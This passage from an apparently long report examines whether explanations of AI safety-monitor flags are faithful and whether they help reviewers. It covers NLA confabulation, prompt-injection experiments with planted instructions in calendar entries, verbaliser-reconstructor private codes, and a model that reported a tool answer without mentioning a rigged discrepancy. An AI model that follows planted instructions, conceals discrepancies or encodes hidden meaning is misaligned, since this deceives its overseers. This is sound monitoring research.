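NLAs often make false claims about the input, which researchers call confabulation. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

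Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two rough guides to which claims in a description are true. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details such as names and quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to rely on.

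These guides are less useful for justifying a flag than for investigating a model, because a decision about a flag often depends on a detail. For example, a nurse's question about overdoses and a request for help with poisoning have much the same theme but differ in what the person wants to know and why. An NLA is least reliable about details of this kind.

A reviewer can check an NLA's claims about the input by reading the input, but then hardly needs the NLA to describe it. An NLA could add more by describing what the model was doing, but those claims are much harder to check. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and another interpretability method supported this. But at the token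 where the model gave its answer, the NLA text also mentioned deception. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone, partly because deception was not mentioned at earlier tokens. A reviewer who saw only the text from the answer token could easily have concluded that the model was lying.

Checking many tokens makes such mistakes less likely but takes more compute, even if the operator explains only flagged items. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of even one transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

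### Identifying an activation without getting every claim right

A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that every claim in it is true. Denamganaï (2026) tested this difference in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using an openly available NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model.

The test measures how closely the reconstructor's output for a description matches the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's description of that conversation's activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The description of the real activation matched better in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï calls this ability "identification".

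The other ability, discrimination, is telling a true description from a similar false one. A language model rewrote each description to make one claim false while keeping nearly everything else the same. In one case, it changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The original matched the activation better than the altered version in just 60.2% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The table shows how much different changes increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation.

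| Change to the description | Average increase in the angle |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Some words replaced, all claims still true | 1.78° |
| Whole description replaced with one from another conversation | 23.86° |

By this measure, a true description in different words was worse than a false one in nearly the same words.

The numbers are small because the reconstructor is already about 22° away from the real activation, and changing one word moves its output by only 1.6°. The movement is almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new angle is:

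cos(new angle) = cos(22°) × cos(1.6°), which gives about 22.06°

Training does little to discourage such errors. Each step rewards the verbaliser for how well its description reconstructs one activation. Training never presents the reconstructor with a true and a false description of the same activation and rewards the verbaliser and reconstructor for preferring the true one. If "trademark" and "copyright" lead to almost the same reconstruction, they earn almost the same reward. Descriptions of different activations lead to very different reconstructions, so training strongly rewards the differences that identify an activation.

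The 60.2% figure comes from only 35 conversations and one NLA, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%. All the altered claims were about the conversation, so the test doesn't show how well NLAs describe a model's plans or intentions. Denamganaï also had to assume the original descriptions were true. Since NLAs invent details, some of the claims were probably false before they were altered, which would push the result towards 50%. The test also doesn't measure what people understand from the text, because the reconstructor made the comparisons. The result mainly shows that an operator can't use a good reconstruction score as proof of any particular claim.

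Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample, also with an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because a similar check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend more on a description's general meaning than on its details.

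A verbaliser and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which false wording carries useful information between them. For example, they might use "red" for activations that represent blue. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of standard training on artificial data, where the true content of each activation was known. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser relied much less on the coded words.

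The released NLAs show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French and shuffled their parts with little loss. In Denamganaï's test, replacing a description with an outside model's paraphrase typically did about 2% as much damage as replacing it with a description from another conversation. Private codes therefore don't explain why the existing NLAs get details wrong, but they are still a risk to test for in new ones.

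### When the text lacks what the detector used

Even a true description may leave out the reason for a flag. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested this with an AI agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent did office tasks such as looking up a calendar entry, and some of the material it read contained planted instructions to send an email or delete a file. In 141 cases the agent chose an unsafe tool, in 99 it encountered planted instructions but did not choose an unsafe tool, and in 40 there were no planted instructions.

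Sinha distinguishes exposure (the agent has read planted instructions) from commitment (it goes on to act unsafely). A monitor trained to separate the unsafe cases from all the others mostly detected exposure. Before the agent acted, a probe on its activations flagged all 141 unsafe cases. It also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent encountered an attack but chose a safe tool.

Sinha then trained monitors only on cases that contained an attack, so that the monitors had to predict the agent's choice. The table shows how well they predicted this choice before the agent acted.

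| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.853 |
| Classifier on the words the agent had read | 0.855 |
| Classifier on one NLA description of each activation | 0.570 |
| Classifier on three NLA descriptions of each activation | 0.704 |

The probe used information in the activations about what the agent would do, but much of that information was missing from the NLA text. The text was much better at preserving whether the agent had been exposed to an attack, with an AUROC of 0.817 for telling attacks from clean cases.

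The descriptions of individual cases would also have misled a reviewer. In two unsafe cases, a user asked about the time of a yoga class, and text planted in the calendar told the agent to send an email or delete a file. The NLA produced text about trades and harvesting errors, which appeared in neither the task nor the planted text. A probe could correctly flag such a case while the NLA's explanation described something irrelevant.

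The 0.570 figure comes from one small NLA, descriptions of at most 80 tokens, and a classifier that only counted words and word pairs. A larger NLA or a more capable reader might recover more information, and the improvement from using three descriptions suggests that some was lost by chance. But an operator who adds an NLA to a probe can't assume that the text contains the information the probe used.

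The amount of variance explained doesn't settle the matter either, because a reconstruction can preserve most of the variance and still lose the probe's signal, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. An engineer can look for this problem by splitting the probe's score in the same way as for an SAE:

w·h + c = w·R(z) + c + w·(h − R(z))

The engineer first rescales R(z) to the length of h, because NLA training ignores length. Suppose the probe scores h at 3.0 and the threshold is 2. If the probe scores the reconstruction at 1.2, the description doesn't contain enough information to raise the flag, and the monitor shouldn't present it as the reason. If the reconstruction scores 2.8, the description does contain enough information, but its individual claims may still be false.

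In Sinha's main experiment, the classifier on visible words did as well as the probe, so a reviewer might learn more from the passages the agent had read than from a description of its activations. The probe was better at detecting exposure, with an AUROC of 1.000 against 0.908 for the better of two text classifiers. An NLA is most likely to be worth using where a probe detects something that the visible text doesn't show, but a reviewer then has little other evidence for checking the NLA's description.

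### Repairs proposed in 2026

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* looks for a way to describe fewer token positions. It examines 4.7 million descriptions of transcripts that involve planted instructions or concealment to find which positions produce descriptions related to the threat. A simple ranking based on the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the model's reply, usually worked better than rankings based on measurements of the model's computation. On three of four datasets, describing the top 5% of positions kept about 96% of the success rate from describing all of them. A 300-token request would then need 15 descriptions instead of 300. But the study counts a description as a success if it concerns the threat, whether or not its details are true.

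*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AVPO, a method meant to reduce invented details. One model reconstructs the input text from the activation without being given the questions about it. A second model then answers those questions using only the reconstruction, so a reader can see whether an error came from the reconstruction or from the answer. AVPO also trains the first model to produce reconstructions that preserve the main point, details, names and numbers. On short texts, this improved recovery of the main point by up to 17 percentage points over the best competing method, and recovery of details by up to 9.

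In a test on summaries of patient notes, AVPO invented patients' names in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for an activation oracle and two similar question-answering methods. AVPO's rate was already 6% before preference training, so the improvement came mainly from reconstructing the text first. It recovered the correct name in only 3% of cases, so it mostly left names out. After preference training, it identified patients' sex correctly 70% of the time, no better than a model with no information about the patient, while the other methods were almost always right. The training also made some reconstructions very repetitive. The comparison did not include an NLA.

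AVPO scored 0.77 for recovering the user's intent on harmful requests, against 0.66 for the best competitor. But a reviewer can usually read the request itself, so a more faithful copy would help mainly when the operator had not kept the original. Even then, it wouldn't explain why the detector flagged the request.

Denamganaï proposes changing NLA training to reward choosing true descriptions over similar false ones. This would address the weakness directly, but developers would need to know which claims are true. That is feasible for claims about a conversation but much harder for claims about a model's intentions.

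Dingeto changes the monitored model instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers while the model trains and rewards the model for keeping chosen content easy to read from its activations:

loss = language-modelling loss + k × classifier loss

The constant k sets how much the classifiers matter. Dingeto tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, using the presence of particular words as the chosen content. With RECAP, a new NLA stated such words truthfully 44% of the time, compared with 6% without it. An independent probe used to check the claims ranked true ones above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

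Dingeto also tested the probe on deliberately deceptive descriptions, replacing true words with the false ones that least affected the reconstruction score. Choosing them this way removed about 87% of the penalty that a false word would otherwise cause, so the score was of little use for detecting them. The probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

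RECAP protects only content that a developer chooses in advance, and it has to be part of the model's training. Its effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developer maintains it. It also shows only that content is present in an activation, not that the model uses it. For a safety monitor, the developer could choose the kinds of harm that the policy names. But a probe that can reliably check whether a prompt involves one of those harms could also raise the flag. The NLA would then only provide claims for the probe to check.

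## Whether reasons help reviewers and the people who are flagged

An accurate explanation of why a detector flagged an input can still be useless to the person who receives it. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people make better or faster decisions. It adds that different users need different explanations.

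A reviewer has to decide whether the flagged item breaks the policy. That depends on the item's content and the policy, so a reviewer can decide correctly without knowing anything about the detector. The detector's reasons may even distract the reviewer. If a probe flagged an item because it contained role-play, the reviewer would still have to judge the request inside the role-play.

An engineer who repairs the detector needs to know what its decision depended on, and sometimes what was happening inside the monitored model. Karne's repair of Qwen3Guard, for example, required knowing that the guard reacted to blunt wording.

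When a monitor flags a request, the person who sent it needs to know which rule applied and which part of the request broke it. If no human or second model has checked the flag, they may also need to know what the detector relied on, since any mistake may lie there. But the same information helps attackers. Someone who learns that the monitor reacted to role-play can resend the request without the role-play.

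### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments on credit card fraud tested explanations on professional reviewers. An online retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score. The retailer's system approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and fraud analysts review most of the rest.

Jesus and colleagues had three of these analysts review purchases in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each purchase. In the second they also saw the score, and in the third they also saw an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

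In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a more realistic version of the experiment with the same three analysts. Half of the purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent, while the second used the real rate of 15%. Analysts could also pass a purchase to a senior colleague. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one with features picked at random and one with irrelevant features such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

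| What the analysts saw | First experiment: accuracy | Time | Second experiment: accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s |
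| Details, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the score improved accuracy. Adding explanations brought no further benefit and slowed the analysts, significantly so with SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

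Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every purchase in the second experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer:

share lost = cost of all mistakes / value of all legitimate purchases

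The researchers assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the price of the purchase and that wrongly blocking a customer costs 0.8 times the price. They valued a legitimate purchase at four times its price because the customer may return. The analysts lost 8.9% with the score alone, 9.0% with random features, and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the real explanations. None of the losses with real explanations differed significantly from the loss with the score alone.

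The analysts were sure of their decision for 24% of purchases with the score alone, and for 27% to 36% with the real explanations. The fake explanations brought no similar increase, and the analysts rated the information much lower than when the explanations were real. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from senseless ones, but they made about equally good decisions with either.

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. They also saw the conditions in a fixed sequence, so by the end they may have learned to ignore the explanations. Still, developers of safety monitors could copy the comparison with fake explanations with little effort. If reviewers do as well with random SAE labels as with real ones, the real labels aren't helping them.

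### Content moderators and highlighted text

Explanations that point to words in the flagged text have done slightly better. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts as text alone, a third with the general rule that the post had supposedly broken, and a third with the relevant words marked. In a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, the marks would identify "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

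The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post when they saw only the text. Marking the relevant words saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while showing the general rule saved no time. Most moderators looked at the rule only when in doubt, presumably because they already knew it. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the marked text.

Accuracy did not change significantly in any condition, which is reassuring because Calabrese and colleagues had deliberately included errors. One post in ten broke no rule, and another one in ten broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. A moderator can compare marked words with the post in a second or two, which probably makes a wrong explanation easier to dismiss.

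Humans had written and corrected the explanations. The best model at the time had an F1 score of only 53% at producing them, and the researchers feared that its errors would hide any benefit. The 7.4% is therefore closer to what good explanations could save than to what an automatic explainer would have saved.

The saving is also small compared with the time that false flags waste. At 18.14 seconds each, the 10,940 flags in the earlier worked example would take 55 hours to review. Marking the words would save about four of those hours. Anthropic's measured rate would produce only 500 flags, which would save more than 52 hours. Explanations might save more time on long conversations, which take longer to review than short posts, but an operator should probably not accept a much less accurate detector to get them.

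### Reviewers who receive wrong advice

Explanations are supposed to help people notice when the AI is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a JAMA study by giving clinicians a deliberately biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study.

In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states used symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to judge the causes of breathing failure in patients described to them. Some saw the model's predictions alone, and others also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without the model.

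| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by only about 2 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful effect is still possible. Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A faithful explanation can show that a model relied on the wrong part of an image, but a clinician may not realise that this is a reason to reject the prediction.

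The effect on correct predictions also seems small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

The format of the advice can matter more than whether it includes reasons. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied members of the public in Germany reporting illegal posts. Participants had to choose which law a post broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggested law with a short rationale. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. A third group worked without AI.

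Each participant in the two assisted groups received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another. When the advice was wrong, 46.0% of people who saw the single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides, even though the wrong law came with the strongest supporting arguments. When the advice was correct, people who saw the single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, though this difference could be due to chance. They were also faster, with a median of 204 seconds against 236.

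An operator can use these figures to choose between the formats. With p for the share of cases in which the AI is right, they give the same accuracy when:

0.867p + 0.460(1 − p) = 0.820p + 0.740(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.86, so arguments on both sides work better if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Few flags in this report's worked examples come close to that accuracy. The estimate is rough because it depends on the small and uncertain difference when the AI is right.

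The experiment does not show how much of the harm came from the rationale, because the interface also highlighted the suggested law and no group saw the highlight without a rationale. The experiment also did not measure false flags, since the posts with wrong advice were all illegal, and Sekwenz and colleagues excluded participants who reported harmless posts. Wrong advice did the most damage when it suggested a law close in meaning to the right one. A safety reviewer may also be likely to miss a mistake when a judge cites a rule that almost fits.

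### Showing reviewers evidence instead of a verdict

In the experiment most like a two-stage review, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and decides whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The system kept the AI's answer when confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people.

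The AI classified 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 uncertain sentences, however, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and the human majority 71.3%. Using people for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping the raters with the uncertain sentences. Only showing them the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their average accuracy. When the AI had reached the right verdict, this evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI had reached the wrong verdict, the evidence did not lower their accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without it.

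Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence produced a larger gain when the AI was right, with raters reaching 86%. But when the AI was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than unaided raters, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters also did significantly worse than unaided raters when they saw a wrong verdict with a confidence score, but not when they saw a wrong verdict alone.

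In another condition, raters saw two outputs from the same fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters no longer over-relied on the AI, but they also did no better than unaided raters on sentences where the AI's own verdict was right. By contrast, the arguments for and against in Sekwenz and colleagues' study protected people from wrong advice. The tasks and participants differed, so neither result settles how well opposing arguments would work for safety flags.

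Giving the raters evidence raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, they did as well without the evidence as with it. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them significantly worse overall.

These results are a problem for a cascade that shows human reviewers the judge's verdict and reasons, because the items that reach them are likely to be difficult ones, where the judge is wrong more often than usual. An operator could instead show reviewers the passages and the policy rule that the judge relied on, and reveal the verdict only after they have decided. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance.

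The comparison with a cascade has limits, because the raters checked facts, for which independent evidence exists on the web. A reviewer judging a user's intentions may have only the conversation as evidence.

### Security analysts and people who oversee AI agents

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in security each judged 16 simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time when shown the AI's confidence and 71% when shown a short written rationale. They were right 78% of the time with a counterfactual explanation, which described what change would have lowered the alert's priority, and 82% with both the confidence and the rationale.

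The written rationales were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took the most effort, but they resemble the test in which an engineer deletes the role-play from a prompt and sees whether the score falls, so they could be useful to both engineers and reviewers. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company. No group in the experiment reviewed alerts without an explanation, so we can't tell whether any of the explanations was better than none.

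Other research on security teams has mostly studied AI assistants. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes Microsoft's trial of its own Security Copilot with 149 novices. They worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate, but the trial was not blinded and nobody has independently repeated it. It also tested the whole assistant, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to the gains.

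Experienced analysts seem to want help understanding an alert more than they want a decision. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mainly asked for help with writing and with interpreting technical data, and made the decisions themselves. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), most of the 25 security practitioners rejected using language models to detect and analyse incidents, and over-reliance was a central concern.

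The analysts have some reason for caution. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites another experiment, in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or included false ones. A reviewer who read only such a summary could not tell what was missing.

People who check the work of AI agents face a similar problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people looked for mistakes in the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary display of the steps, they missed small errors that had important effects. With a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

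None of these experiments had people review flags from a two-stage safety monitor, and none compared a readable detector with a separate explainer or a reasoning judge. None measured whether reasons help people whose requests a monitor has flagged, for example by helping them appeal successfully. Without such studies, the evidence has to come from fraud, medicine and content moderation.

### How a convincing reason can protect a false flag

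Suppose a nurse asks which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. A probe flags the question because the wording resembles requests about poisoning in its training data. A separate explainer then writes that the user wants to find a lethal dose without raising suspicion. The reviewer reads this explanation before the question, so they interpret the question as an attempt to hide something and confirm the flag.

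The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the probe reacted to wording, not to suspicion. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the wording, and the reviewer might then have noticed the probe's weakness, which is that a nurse would use the same words.

The reviewer may also count the same evidence twice, because the flag and the explanation look like independent findings even though both come from the same prompt. As with InterpGuard's labels, a safety concept in the explanation adds little evidence that the flag is correct if it appears almost as often in mistaken flags as in correct ones.

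If the operator trains the next version of the detector on reviewers' decisions, the nurse's question will be labeled as harmful in the training data. The new detector will then be more likely to flag similar questions, and its accuracy will look better than it is because the operator is testing it against labels that include the reviewer's mistake.

No experiment described here kept the flag the same and compared a faithful reason with an equally convincing unfaithful one. Amarasinghe and colleagues came closest by using random features as explanations, which did not worsen the analysts' decisions. But the analysts recognised those explanations as poor, so the result is little evidence about convincing ones. Jain and colleagues did use convincing text, and found that when it accompanied a wrong verdict it could lead reviewers to over-rely on the AI and repeat its mistake. They did not test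 whether the text described how the AI had reached its verdict.

Faithful explanations would not have prevented all of these errors. An explanation can accurately describe the false assumption that led to a judge's verdict, and a reviewer may find it just as persuasive as an unfaithful one. Claims that reviewers can check against the item protect them better, which may be why wrong explanations did not mislead Snapchat's moderators.

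### Legal duties to give reasons

Laws on automated decisions differ in what a stated reason must accurately describe. That determines whether a system could satisfy them if one method flags an input and another explains the flag. Most safety flags on a chatbot probably fall outside these laws, since a refused answer is rarely a decision with legal effects.

The strictest example is Regulation B, a US federal rule that requires lenders to give rejected credit applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored.

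A lender could use a separate explainer under this rule only if it were faithful. A list of the strongest features, like InterpGuard's, could fail because it might name a factor that had helped the applicant. An exact split of a linear score could pass if its labels were accurate and the unlabelled part was too small to affect the decision. The commentary lets lenders choose how to select the principal reasons. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and another uses the average for all applicants. Two lenders could therefore give different reasons for the same score and both comply.

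The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. By comparison, CADE's explanations of Android malware listed an average of 45 features.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that store users' content to give a statement of reasons when they remove content or suspend an account for breaking the law or the service's terms. It has applied in full since February 2024. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule, and why the content breaks it. It must also say whether the service used automation to find the content or to make the decision.

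Article 17 does not require an account of a detector's internal computation. If a probe finds a post and a human or a reasoning judge then makes the decision, the statement can explain that second decision. This suits a cascade, provided the second decision really replaces the first. Sekwenz and colleagues mention research on using language models to write these statements. A model that writes one after someone else has decided is a post-hoc explainer, and the service has to ensure that the facts it gives are the ones the decision relied on.

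The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to information about automated decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Courts across the EU must follow this interpretation of the right.

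The court held that a complex formula would not be a clear enough explanation, so a list of a probe's weights would fail even though it is faithful. The court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A separate explainer could produce such a counterfactual, and the company could check it by running the original detector on the changed data. If disclosure would reveal trade secrets, the company has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

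Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a further right to an explanation to people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, such as job or loan applicants. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027, so people may have to wait until then to use the right.

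A separate explainer could help meet this duty, but a description of a model's activations would not be enough. If a bank employee rejected a loan after seeing a risk score, the applicant would need to know how much the employee relied on the score and what else the employee considered. That information would have to come from the employee and the bank's records.
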